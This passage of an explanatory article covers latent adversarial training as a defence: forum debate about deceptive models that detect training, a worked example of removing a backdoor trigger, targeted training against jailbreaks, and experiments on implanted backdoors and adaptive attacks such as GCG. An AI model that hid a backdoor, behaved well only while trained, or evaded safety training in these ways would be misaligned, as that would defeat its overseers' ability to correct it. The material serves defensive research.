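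The commenter suggested a single limit on the total change across all activations. With a limit of 10 and a layer of 1,000 activations, the Surgeon could change one activation by 10 or all of them by 0.01. A limit of 0.01 on each activation would also allow the second attack but not the first, which is the one that would flip the switch. The choice of norm therefore affects what kinds of hidden behaviour the method can find, as well as how strong the attack is.

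Jermyn agreed, and suggested that the limit on each activation should depend on how large activations can get in that network. In the worst case, where every weight and input is 1, each layer of *N* units multiplies the values by *N*, so they reach *N*<sup>*d*</sup> after *d* layers. This limit is too loose to be useful, since ten layers of 100 units give 10<sup>20</sup>. Calculating the limit from the actual weights gives a tighter one. He also liked penalising the Surgeon for the size of its changes instead of imposing a fixed limit.

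### Deceptive models and scrambled activations

Jermyn doesn't expect the method to work on a model that is already robustly deceptive, meaning one that behaves well in training because it detects that it is being trained. Such a model might arrange its internal calculations so that no simple change reveals what it would do later. "Once the model is deceptive its really game-over", he writes. The Surgeon therefore has to work from the start of training. Jermyn suspects that deception at that stage would consist of a small circuit that detects training and a switch connected to it.

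This timing matters because developers often want to repair a model that already exists. It also depends on deception developing gradually. Another commenter asked whether a more capable model might go from honest to thoroughly deceptive without a stage in between where small changes would expose it. Jermyn acknowledged that he was assuming it would not. He thought a sudden change was more likely in a model assembled from separately trained parts than in one trained as a whole from scratch. He agreed that strengthening the Surgeon as the model improves would help.

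A commenter called Jozdien raised an objection that applies even to models with no tendency to deceive. Training rewards the Agent for withstanding the Surgeon, which it could do by becoming safe, but also by scrambling its activations so that the Surgeon can't find anything useful to change. Jozdien asked why training should favour becoming safe.

Stephen Casper, who later led some of the first experiments with latent adversarial training on language models, replied that the method would not generally favour scrambling. A model would have to know what its activations were and be able to control them to scramble them on purpose, and deliberately steering its own training in this way is very hard. He added that most accounts of machine learning treat a model's internals only as the means of carrying out the computation, not as part of the problem the model is learning to solve.

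This answers a version of the objection in which the model scrambles itself deliberately, but Jozdien's version doesn't require any intention. Training adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss under attack, so it can produce scrambled activations if they lower that loss. Something similar had already happened in defences for image classifiers, where Athalye and colleagues found scrambled gradients.

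Jermyn conceded more in his reply than Casper did. He agreed that the method pushes a model towards internals that are harder to attack, and said it was an open question whether training would more easily produce scrambled activations or real robustness. When Jozdien suggested that a model need only become too obscure for one particular Surgeon, Jermyn answered that this could certainly happen. His remedy is a stronger Surgeon, but that is hard to reconcile with his wish to keep the Surgeon simple enough for people to understand.

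The objection can be tested with attackers that target other layers, use another search method or go through the input. If the model has only learned to evade the attacker it trained against, these should still succeed. A low loss against the original Surgeon is therefore poor evidence of robustness.

### What the method assumes about activations

The proposal to attack activations assumes that a network discards much of the raw detail in its input, such as pixels, tokens or stones, as it computes, and keeps the more compressed and abstract information that it needs for its output. Jermyn cites the rich conceptual structure that researchers have found in the layers of several kinds of model. On this premise, Casper and colleagues adopted the working hypothesis that many failures that are difficult to produce from the input may be easier to produce from the activations.

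Suppose a thousand different prompts could persuade a language model that a dangerous request is legitimate. An attacker working on the input has to find them one at a time. If the model represents "this request is legitimate" in roughly the same way each time, an attacker working on the activations only has to produce that state once, and training the model to behave well in it may protect against all thousand prompts. Attacking the activations loses this advantage if the model represents each case differently.

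Another commenter, Zeyu Qin, doubted that choosing the right change to the internal state is easier than finding a bad input. For language models, part of the answer is that tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't move a word slightly in the direction of the gradient but can move an activation that way. Pixels already allow small steps, so for image models the advantage would have to come mostly from the internal state being more abstract. In either case, finding a change that does damage is easier than finding one that corresponds to a real danger.

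Most of the states an attacker can create match no real input, which is the main drawback of attacking a model's internal state. A network takes a finite number of possible inputs, whereas its activations vary almost continuously. In Go, each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3<sup>361</sup> arrangements of stones, or about 10<sup>172</sup>. Even so many arrangements produce only isolated points in an activation space with thousands of dimensions.

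Training on unreachable states need not do harm, because a model that behaves well throughout a region of activation space also behaves well at the real states inside it. But such training can use up capacity that the model needs for real inputs and penalise useful abilities. To predict what a hostile opponent will do, for instance, a model must compute what that opponent would want. A Surgeon might connect that computation to the model's own output and make a harmless model look dangerous, even if no input could do the same.

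Hubinger's penalty handles this through its first factor, which is zero for a situation that can't occur. The Surgeon has no equivalent factor, so every change within its limits counts in full, even if it could never occur. Those limits, on the size of the change and the number of altered activations, are a rough substitute, assuming that states close to those of real inputs are more likely to matter.

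The opposite problem is that some real attacks may lie outside the budget. Training against changes of size up to ε around the activations *f*(*x*) covers a new attack *x*′ only if

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le\varepsilon$$

for at least one training example *x*. Even then, the search must have been good enough to find changes as damaging as the one that *x*′ causes, and the output that training demanded near *x* must also be right for *x*′. A larger ε covers more real attacks but also many more unreachable states. The premise about abstraction amounts to a hope that at some layer of the network, attacks that look very different as inputs are close together, so that a moderate ε is enough.

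### Two different proposals for Go

A Go program that loses a ring of stones has made an honest mistake, which Hubinger explicitly counts as acceptable behaviour. It has no hidden trigger and no plan to misbehave. Christiano's reason for expecting a switch also applies only to failures that require intelligence, and a Go program can lose its stones without any part of it working towards that. The argument from RSA-2048 therefore gives little reason to expect latent adversarial training to help in Go. The premise about abstraction still applies, as does the practical appeal of an attack that takes little compute.

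Tseng and colleagues have suggested the method for two different purposes. In the first version of their paper, in June 2024, they proposed it as a way to help a victim generalise from a small number of adversarial strategies. In the January 2025 revision, they propose it as a way to find attacks faster, so that the victim can train on many more of them. These purposes correspond to the two gaps that the revised abstract identifies, in how efficiently defences generalise and in how diverse the training is. The method could serve either purpose without serving the other.

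The claim about generalisation assumes that different cyclic attacks produce similar activations at some layer of the network. If so, perturbing the activations from a few known attacks would cover those that unfamiliar attacks produce, and the defender wouldn't need to find a board position for each perturbation. Some of the Go results support this assumption, since an adversary trained against one defended program also won a good share of its games against another. Tseng and colleagues' diagnosis, that the networks fail to represent cyclic shapes as a class, is evidence against it. If they are right, there may be no common concept for an attacker to perturb, and training around one ring may help little against the next.

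Latent adversarial training also assumes that the correct answer stays the same after the change. That is reasonable for a small change to a picture, but in Go a single stone can save a ring-shaped group and so change the correct evaluation. If a latent attacker changes the activations as that stone would, and the network is trained to keep its original evaluation, it learns to ignore the information it needs. A defender would have to choose perturbations that don't affect whether the group lives or dies, or calculate a new correct answer for each one.

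Finding attacks faster would help because the search for attacks used by far the larger share of the compute in the nine rounds of adversarial training. Unlike the adversaries in those experiments, defenders can compute gradients through the victim's network, so they could find a harmful change to the activations in a few gradient steps, whereas an adversary has to play a great many games.

However, this method gives the defender only a set of activations inside the network, not a way to win at Go. To turn them into an attack, someone would have to find a board position that produces similar activations and a sequence of legal moves that leads to it. The victim would have to choose its share of those moves, since it builds the ring itself. Searching for such a game might take as much compute as training an adversary in the usual way.

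A defender could skip that step and train the victim on the altered activations directly. That would be fast, but the activations would be artificial, so the training would protect the victim from real opponents only if robustness to artificial states carried over to real games. The June 2024 proposal depends on the same kind of generalisation. Latent search avoids this dependence only if it leads to real games, for instance by directing an ordinary adversary towards positions that the victim is likely to misjudge.

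Go is a zero-sum game, so a program could in theory be fully robust and still play well on average, as Tseng and colleagues point out. This favours either kind of defence, because it makes Christiano's first condition, that the model can avoid failure without giving up much else, at least possible to satisfy on real boards. The argument does not extend to activations that no board can produce, and a victim might have to play worse to withstand every change to its activations.

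## How does latent adversarial training work, step by step?

Latent adversarial training turns Jermyn's idea of a Surgeon into an optimisation problem. Casper and colleagues write it as standard adversarial training with the perturbation moved inside the network:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

As before, *f* is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, *g* is the rest, and θ contains the weights of both. The perturbation δ has one entry for each activation at that layer, so in a transformer it adds a vector to the residual stream at each token position.

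Casper and colleagues perturb the network's activations only during training. They say they are not defending against someone who can change the activations directly, so robustness to latent attacks is useful only if it also protects the model against real inputs.

### One training iteration

In practice, each iteration has the following steps:

1. Take a batch of examples and run each input *x* through the lower layers to get its activations *f*(*x*).
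2. Set δ to zero or to a small random value.
3. Run *f*(*x*) + δ through the remaining layers, compute the loss and its gradient with respect to δ, and move δ a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. With the *L*<sub>2</sub> norm, which is ordinary length, this means multiplying δ by ε/‖δ‖.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, typically for a total of 8 or 16 attack steps.
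6. Keep δ fixed, compute the loss on *f*(*x*) + δ, and update the weights to lower it. Some recipes make several updates with the same δ.
7. Update the weights on ordinary examples as well, with no perturbation.
8. Discard δ and start again with a new batch.

Steps 2 to 5 are projected gradient descent (PGD), applied to activations instead of pixels. Step 7 is not part of the formula above, but most recipes for language models include some version of it. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines steps 6 and 7 in one objective, the loss on the clean example plus a constant times the worst-case loss under a latent attack.

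### A worked example

A very small network shows how this can remove a weakness that an input attack misses. Suppose a classifier has a backdoor with a trigger of strength *t*, which is 0 on clean data and 1 when the full trigger is present. The network has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = 2, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(10t-9)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the second unit stays at zero until *t* exceeds 0.9. The network's score is *h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*·*h*<sub>2</sub>, with *w* = −4, and a positive score is correct. On clean data the score is 2. With the full trigger, *h*<sub>2</sub> is 1 and the score falls to −2, which is wrong.

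Suppose the developer tries standard adversarial training with an attacker who can raise *t* only to 0.5. The second unit computes ReLU(−4), which is 0, so the score stays at 2. The gradient of the loss with respect to *w* is proportional to *h*<sub>2</sub>, so it is also zero, and training never moves *w* from −4. The attacker gets no gradient either, because small changes to *t* have no effect.

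A latent attacker changes *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> directly. With a budget of ε = 1 in the *L*<sub>2</sub> norm, the most damaging change points in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

$$\delta = -\frac{(1,\,-4)}{\sqrt{1^2+4^2}} = (-0.243,\; 0.970)$$

This lowers the score from 2 to −2.12. Now *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0.970 instead of 0, so *w* receives a gradient. Suppose the developer trains only *w*, with a learning rate of 1 and the logistic loss, ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>) for a score *s*. Each update then adds *h*<sub>2</sub>/(1 + *e*<sup>*s*</sup>) to *w*. The first adds 0.970 × 0.893 = 0.87. The attacker then finds a new δ for the new weight, and training continues:

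| Update | Attacker's δ | Score under latent attack | *w* after the update | Score with the full trigger after the update |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | (−0.243, 0.970) | −2.12 | −3.13 | −1.13 |
| 2 | (−0.304, 0.953) | −1.29 | −2.39 | −0.39 |
| 3 | (−0.386, 0.922) | −0.59 | −1.79 | +0.21 |

After three updates, the network gives the right answer even with the full trigger, although the trigger never appeared in training. A latent attacker can still push the score to −0.05, because it can lower *h*<sub>1</sub> as well as raise *h*<sub>2</sub>. No real input can lower *h*<sub>1</sub> in this example, since it is always 2.

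This example is built to favour the method. The backdoor has a unit of its own, the attacker perturbs exactly the layer where that unit sits, and the full trigger moves the activations by exactly the budget. Small changes to the set-up can make the training fail or do harm:

- **An earlier attack.** Before the ReLU, the second unit's value on clean data is −9. An attacker with a budget of 1 can raise it only to −8, so *h*<sub>2</sub> stays at zero and *w* never changes.
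- **A smaller budget.** With ε = 0.1, the network needs more than 130 updates to withstand the full trigger, instead of three.
- **A trigger in two parts.** Suppose the harmful term is −4·*h*<sub>2</sub>·*h*<sub>3</sub> and both units are zero on clean data. The gradient for each unit is then zero, and an attacker who starts from δ = 0 has no reason to change either. A random start can avoid this problem.
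- **A unit with an honest use.** Suppose *h*<sub>2</sub> also responds to ordinary inputs for which a negative score is right. Training that weakens *w* will then damage the network's answers on those inputs, while training on ordinary data will push *w* back.

The last case resembles the difficulty in Go, where the activations that mark a ring of stones as dead may be wrong in one position and right in another.

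### Targeted attacks

The attacker in the formula is untargeted, so it succeeds by causing any wrong output. This suits a classifier with a few labels, but many of a language model's possible wrong outputs are harmless. If the right output is a refusal, the attacker can succeed by making the model produce gibberish, and the model then learns to avoid gibberish as well as harmful answers.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted attacker instead. Each training example consists of a harmful request *x*, a harmless answer *y* and a harmful answer *ỹ*. In the simplest version, the attacker minimises the loss on the harmful answer:

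$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

To defend against jailbreaks, they give both the attacker and the model a term that pulls towards one answer and a term that pushes away from the other. With *P*<sub>δ</sub> for the probability that the perturbed model gives an answer, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\delta(\tilde y) - \log\big(1-P_\delta(y)\big)$$

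$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P_\delta(y) - \log\big(1-P_\delta(\tilde y)\big)$$

The attacker changes δ to minimise the first loss, and training changes the weights to minimise the second. The two losses are the same except that *y* and *ỹ* are swapped.

The form of the term that pushes the model away from the harmful answer affects how stable training is. When the harmful answer has a probability of 0.9, −log(1 − *P*) is 2.3, but at a probability of 0.01 it is only 0.01, so training has little left to gain once the harmful answer is unlikely. In its comparison of jailbreak defences, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more compact version with a single objective, the loss on *y* minus the loss on *ỹ*, which the attacker maximises and the model minimises. As written, this objective has no lower limit, because the model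 can always reduce it further by making the harmful answer even less likely.

The same scheme works with other kinds of training. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains a model on pairs of answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both changes against a frozen copy of the original model. In the latent version, Sheshadri and colleagues have the attacker optimise this loss with the "preferred" and "rejected" labels swapped. To make a model forget a text, they have the attacker look for the perturbation that makes the model most likely to reproduce it, and train the model to give the text a low probability despite the perturbation.

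To use a targeted attacker, the developer must know what bad behaviour looks like, but not which prompts would produce it. Untargeted training is easier to apply to failures nobody has described because it needs only examples of good behaviour, but Sheshadri and colleagues found it much weaker against some jailbreaks.

### The first versions, in image classifiers

Computer vision researchers trained networks on perturbed activations before Jermyn proposed the method for alignment, but for different reasons. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (2017), Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues mainly wanted higher accuracy on ordinary images the network had not seen, and treated robustness to attack as a useful by-product.

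Their method needs almost no extra computation because ordinary training already computes the gradient of the loss at every layer. They store the sign of each gradient, multiply it by ε, and add the result to the activations of the next batch. The next batch mostly contains images of other classes, so the stored gradients tend to push each image's activations towards the wrong class. But they don't optimise the perturbation for the image that receives it, so the attack is much weaker than PGD.

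In a small test with greyscale CIFAR-10 images and a network of two hidden layers, this raised accuracy on ordinary images from 39.5% to 43.3%. Standard adversarial training with one-step attacks reached only 40.5%, but it made the network slightly more robust to adversarial examples.

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) called their method latent adversarial training three years before Jermyn used the name, in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*. They had found that image classifiers given standard adversarial training were still easy to fool through small changes to their inner layers. They wanted to make classifiers more robust to small pixel changes, which standard adversarial training already addresses.

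The argument relies on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change to its input. If the extractor magnifies changes by at most *K<sub>f</sub>* and the head by at most *K<sub>g</sub>*, the whole network magnifies them by at most *K<sub>f</sub>K<sub>g</sub>*. Making the head more robust can therefore make the whole network more robust, but a robust network can still have a fragile head.

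Kumari and colleagues start with an adversarially trained classifier and train it for a few more passes through the data. The loss is a weighted sum of the loss under attacks on the input and the loss under attacks on one inner layer, with weights of 20% and 80% in their best CIFAR-10 setting. After two passes through CIFAR-10, the network correctly labelled 53.8% of images under a PGD attack on the pixels, compared with 47.1% after the same amount of additional standard adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images rose from 87.3% to 87.8%. On a subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, accuracy under attack rose from 17.5% to 22.0%, but clean accuracy fell by two percentage points.

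The strength of the latent attack made a large difference. When Kumari and colleagues replaced PGD with a one-step attack on the same layer, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was only 48.8%. Their other tests also used small changes to pixels. Casper and colleagues later used the method to defend against kinds of attack not seen in training.

### Which activations to perturb

Developers choose the layer mostly by trial and error. Casper and colleagues tried several layers of each network and looked for good performance on both clean and attacked data. In a convolutional image classifier, they perturbed the activations after the last block of convolutions. In transformers, early layers worked best, specifically layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat, a small chat model from Meta. They consistently got better results from perturbing a transformer's residual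 stream directly than from perturbing the quantities that the attention mechanism computes from it.

Choosing the layer this way weakens the evidence, because Casper and colleagues compared layers for the text classifier using the same human-written attacks as in their main experiment. A developer who faces unknown attacks can't choose a layer this way, and a layer chosen using known attacks may work less well against others.

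Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing several layers at once. They settled on four layers, spread evenly through the network, each with its own perturbation budget. To defend against jailbreaks, they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32, and the attacker optimised all four perturbations together. Perturbing a single layer exposes a weakness only if a change there can trigger it, as the worked example shows. Perturbing several makes the training less dependent on choosing the right layer, but it also gives the attacker more ways to create states that no input could produce.

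How well the model can repair the damage also depends on the depth at which the correction is made. He and colleagues studied a form of the method that needs less compute, for language models used as classifiers. They froze the model and trained only a small module that corrects the activations at one layer. Modules in early or middle layers worked much better than one near the end. Their explanation is that the perturbation has spread through many layers by then, so a small correction can no longer remove it.

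In targeted training, Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the token positions of the prompt. The attacker finds δ using the harmful answer, and the model then trains on the harmless one, so only the prompt tokens are the same in both steps. The restriction also stops the attacker from forcing out harmful words at the positions where the model is about to write them, which would resemble the final-layer attacks that Jermyn wanted to exclude.

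Perturbing too few token positions can leave a model vulnerable. He and colleagues tested their classifiers against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that uses gradients to choose a string of tokens to add to the prompt. The attack succeeded 61% of the time when they perturbed and corrected only the last token, compared with 26% when they covered the last 20. Later layers combine information from many positions, so a correction at the last token can't undo the influence of the others.

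### How large a change to allow

A person can check by eye that changes to an image within the budget leave the correct label unchanged, but can't judge by looking at a change to a network's activations whether it has altered the meaning of the input. Casper and colleagues say that they found no principled way to choose the budget ε and that the method took more effort to configure than standard adversarial training.

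The strength of an attack with a given ε also depends on the scale of the activations, which is arbitrary. In the worked example, suppose the developer doubles both hidden units and halves the weights applied to them. The score stays the same for every input, but an attacker with ε = 1 can now lower it by only 2.06 instead of 4.12. Training could in principle make the activations larger, which would lower the loss under latent attack without making the model safer.

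Units within a layer can also differ in scale. One may vary between 0 and 0.1 and another between −50 and 50, so a change of 1 is enormous for the first and trivial for the second. Casper and colleagues scaled each unit's perturbation by how much that unit varies within the batch to correct for this, but found no clear difference in the results. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a related correction when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books. With the correction, the model forgot less but also lost less of its general ability.

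Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range between the lowest and highest values found anywhere in the unperturbed batch. This rules out extreme values that would break the network for uninteresting reasons. The limit is loose because a unit that normally stays near zero can still rise to the highest value of any other unit.

The effect of the perturbation budget ε also depends on which layer is attacked. A perturbation at an earlier layer passes through more layers, each of which can magnify it. In one experiment on forgetting, Sheshadri and colleagues had to use a smaller budget when they moved the attack to an earlier layer, because with the larger one the attack prevented the model from learning to forget.

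To set the budget ε, Kumari and colleagues attack the input, measure how far the activations at the chosen layer move on average, and make ε proportional to that distance. This keeps the latent attack on a realistic scale, but the scale comes from attacks the developer already has, and an unfamiliar attack may move the activations further. Sheshadri and colleagues instead try a range of budgets and keep one that works well, which has the same weakness as choosing layers by their results.

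Budgets from different papers are hard to compare because the models and layers differ. Assogba and colleagues use a budget of 6, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which trains models not to leak information, uses 2. The larger budget doesn't necessarily mean a stronger attack. It also matters whether the budget applies to each token position or to the whole prompt. With a budget of 6 per position, an attacker can make a total change of length 60 to a 100-token prompt.

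### Protecting ordinary behaviour

A model can become useless while learning to withstand latent attacks, for example by refusing every request. To prevent this, Sheshadri and colleagues add one of two losses on harmless requests, with no perturbation applied. One is a supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains the model to reproduce the answers in a set of ordinary conversations. The other penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the original.

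Suppose the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the new one gives them 60% and 40%. The KL penalty is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4}\approx 0.09$$

It is zero if the probabilities have not changed.

Sheshadri and colleagues used fine-tuning for Llama-2 and the KL penalty for the more capable Llama-3, and found that the penalty generally worked better. They suggest that it preserves more of a model's abilities when the answers in the dataset are worse than the model's own. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses both, and gives the KL term half the weight of each other term.

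Some developers use neither. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) train on 66 short statements about personality and stop early to protect the model's abilities. They stopped training their main model after 30 iterations, when its performance on ordinary tasks began to fall.

Training can also fail for numerical reasons. Sheshadri and colleagues report that handling NaN values ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation) and training on ordinary data were both important for stability.

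### Random perturbations as a control

Training with any kind of noise can make a network less sensitive to small changes. Casper and colleagues therefore also train models with random perturbations of the same length as the attacker's, to test whether the attacker's work better. If random ones worked equally well, the extra computation needed to find a damaging δ would be unnecessary.

The difference in effect between a random and an adversarial change grows with the number of dimensions. In a space of *d* dimensions, only about 1/√*d* of a random vector's length typically lies along any particular direction. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations at each token position, and √4,096 is 64, so a random change at one position has roughly 1/64 of the immediate effect on the loss of an equally long change along the gradient.

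In early experiments, random perturbations inside the network had less effect than adversarial ones. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that their adversarial perturbations made the network confuse two classes of image, while random perturbations of the same size left the classes clearly separate inside it. When Kumari and colleagues trained with random noise at the inner layer, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 47.0%, about the same as with further standard adversarial training and well below the 53.8% they got by training with latent attacks.

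Random perturbations can also serve as a training method. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds them to selected layers of a language model for just 20 training steps, then averages the new weights with the original ones to limit side effects. This avoids the computation needed to search for each perturbation, so it is a useful baseline as well as a control.

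### What the training costs

Each attack step and each weight update needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. With 16 attack steps and four updates, an iteration takes 20 pairs of passes, five times as many as four ordinary updates. If the developer perturbs only one layer, the attack steps can skip the layers below it, because *f*(*x*) stays the same while δ changes. The saving is small for an early layer, since each attack step at layer 4 of 32 must still run the other 28.

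Three recipes from 2026 show how much the settings vary. The last column is the number of iterations multiplied by the attack steps and updates in each iteration. It excludes any separate passes on ordinary data.

| Recipe | Layers perturbed | ε | Attack steps | Weight updates | Iterations | Pairs of passes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assogba and colleagues | Embedding, 8, 16, 24 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 500 | 10,000 |
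| Merzouk and colleagues | Embedding, 8, 16, 24, 30 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 30 | 600 |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | Four, at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the depth | 2 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 600 |

All three train a small set of added weights (a low-rank adapter) and leave the original weights frozen. This saves memory and reduces the computation per update, but the attack still has to run through the full model.

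Latent attacks take far less compute than a search for adversarial text. Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method with R2D2, which trains a model on token strings found by GCG. Their method took 9 times as many passes through the model as ordinary refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. This count exaggerates the practical difference because it ignores how many passes a computer can run in parallel. R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as their method.

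The gap in computation also depends on how the search for text attacks works. He and colleagues used a version of R2D2 that keeps and refreshes a pool of earlier attacks instead of finding every attack from scratch. It took about 22 times as much computation per step as latent adversarial training for a model with 8 billion parameters, and about 5 times as much for one with 3 billion.

Most of this advantage comes from optimising continuous numbers instead of discrete tokens, and attacking a deeper layer adds little. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested a method that perturbs only the token embeddings, and it took 9 times as many passes as refusal training, the same as latent adversarial training.

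He and colleagues estimate that the search for δ still takes about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training when it uses eight attack steps. They tried to reduce this by running the attack on a smaller copy of the model and applying the resulting δ to the full one. Removing a quarter of the units in the copy's feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, cut the total computation by 20%, but the success rate of GCG against the trained model rose from 26% to 33%. Removing half of the units raised it to 89%, because attacks found on the smaller copy no longer worked well enough on the full model to train it.

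## Does latent adversarial training stop kinds of attack it never trained on?

Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training (LAT) on an image classifier, a text classifier and a language model, using attacks that the models had not been trained on. LAT usually did better than standard adversarial training, but the advantage was large only for the image classifier.

### How the experiments worked

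In each experiment, Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to implant backdoors, then fine-tuned it on clean data with one of three methods: standard adversarial training, LAT, or training with random perturbations of the same length as LAT's. The clean data contained neither the backdoor triggers nor the attacks used in the final tests. Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor by itself, but all three methods include it, so the comparison shows what each kind of perturbation adds.

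The results depend on the perturbation budget and on when training stops, so the researchers ran each method several times with different budgets and saved the model at several points in each run. They plotted each saved model's change in performance on clean data against its change in performance under attack. Each method's best models form a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. A model is on the curve if no other model from the same method beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. A larger area under the curve means the method offers better compromises between the two measures.

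This comparison makes every method look better than it would in practice, because only someone who has the held-out attacks can tell which models are on the curve. A developer preparing for unknown attacks may end up with a much worse model.

### Image classifiers

The image experiment used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the ImageNet photographs. Casper and colleagues implanted eight backdoors, four triggered by a 64×64-pixel patch and four by a natural feature that some of the photographs already contained. They then trained the network for one pass through the clean images.

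Casper and colleagues took the held-out attacks from a collection introduced in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). The collection began with four new attacks, including one that adds fog to the image and one that adds snow. A later version contains 20 attacks, and they used 18 of them. They left out PGD and the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues because these are too close to what standard adversarial training uses.

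LAT produced every model on the trade-off curves. Its gain in area under the curve was 68% greater than that of standard adversarial training for both the held-out attacks and the patch backdoors, and 1.5% greater for the natural-feature backdoors. These percentages compare the two methods' gains and don't measure the share of attacks that failed. For example, if standard adversarial training had enlarged the area by 10 units, LAT would have enlarged it by 16.8 units in the first two cases and by 10.15 in the third.

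One possible reason for the near-tie on natural features is that a network can ignore a strange patch without getting worse at recognising ordinary photographs, but may need the natural feature to recognise them.

Most of the models produced by standard adversarial training had learned to resist small pixel changes but were less robust to the held-out attacks than the network had been before this training.

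Kang and colleagues had found a milder form of the same problem. They score a network by comparing its accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack, so a score of 100 means the two are equal. An ordinary network averaged 14.0 over six unseen attacks. Standard adversarial training raised that average to 42.3 with a budget of 4, but only to 31.8 with a budget of 32. However, the larger budget raised the score against the kind of attack used in training from 72.1 to 88.1.

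In that study, standard adversarial training always did better than no adversarial training, but in the later one it usually did worse. Casper and colleagues don't think the results conflict, because standard adversarial training also improved robustness to the held-out attacks in some of their own runs.

### A text classifier

The text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, had to decide whether a passage described someone being injured. Its backdoors were eight mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the training data. One sentence, labelled "non-injurious", described an AI accident in which everybody died. These backdoors are closer to memorised mistakes than to a trigger that works in any text.

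Casper and colleagues perturbed the token embeddings for standard adversarial training and a deeper layer for LAT. None of the methods trained on altered text, so the experiment compares attacks at two depths inside the network more than it compares input attacks with latent ones.

The held-out attacks were deceptive passages that people had written for an earlier study of injury classifiers. LAT's gain in area under the trade-off curve was 1.1% greater than standard training's on these passages and 1.0% greater on the backdoors. Its advantage was concentrated among models that balanced clean and robust performance fairly evenly, and it did not outperform standard training along the whole curve.

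A difference of 1% is small, and choosing LAT's layer with the help of these same passages may account for some of it.

### A language model

For text generation, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. They also implanted eight backdoors, each a keyword such as "alpha" followed by a nonsensical sentence. They then applied the three methods while training on 10,000 desirable examples.

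They did this twice, with different datasets. One, from Anthropic, pairs preferred replies with rejected ones. The other, BeaverTails, labels answers as harmless or harmful. The researchers measured the model's loss on each kind of text. A higher loss on harmful text or on a backdoor sentence means the model has become less likely to write it.

On BeaverTails, latent adversarial training gave a better trade-off than standard training between forgetting harmful text and keeping harmless text. On the Anthropic data, no method made the model forget harmful text without also forgetting harmless text, because the preferred and rejected replies were so similar that the loss on both rose and fell together.

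LAT removed the backdoors better than standard training on the Anthropic data but worse on BeaverTails, although the backdoors were identical. The better method may therefore depend on the ordinary training data, and a developer who doesn't know the backdoor can't find out which one to use.

Some runs made the backdoors stronger, and the developer could not have noticed this from the clean data. With certain settings and stopping points, each of the three methods lowered the loss on the backdoor sentences, so the model was more likely to produce them than before.

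These experiments also did not include jailbreaks. They measured the probability the model assigned to given harmful text, not whether an attacker could get the model to write such text.

### Held-out attacks and adaptive attackers

A held-out attack is a type of attack that the developer did not use in training. It is a better test than repeating the training attack, but it can still be much easier to withstand than an attacker who adapts to the defence.

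The human-written passages and the backdoor triggers existed before the defence did, and nobody changed them in response to it. The image attacks are harder to withstand because they use gradients from the defended network. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the snowflakes until the network makes a mistake, but it always uses snow. An adaptive attacker could notice that the network withstands snow and try something else, or look for a weakness that LAT itself had introduced.

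Go shows how much this can matter, since the cyclic adversary that KataGo had learned to beat became effective again after further training.

Language-model defences have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences rely on how the developer arranges and marks the text in a prompt. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

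LAT was not among the 12 defences, so this study does not show that it fails.

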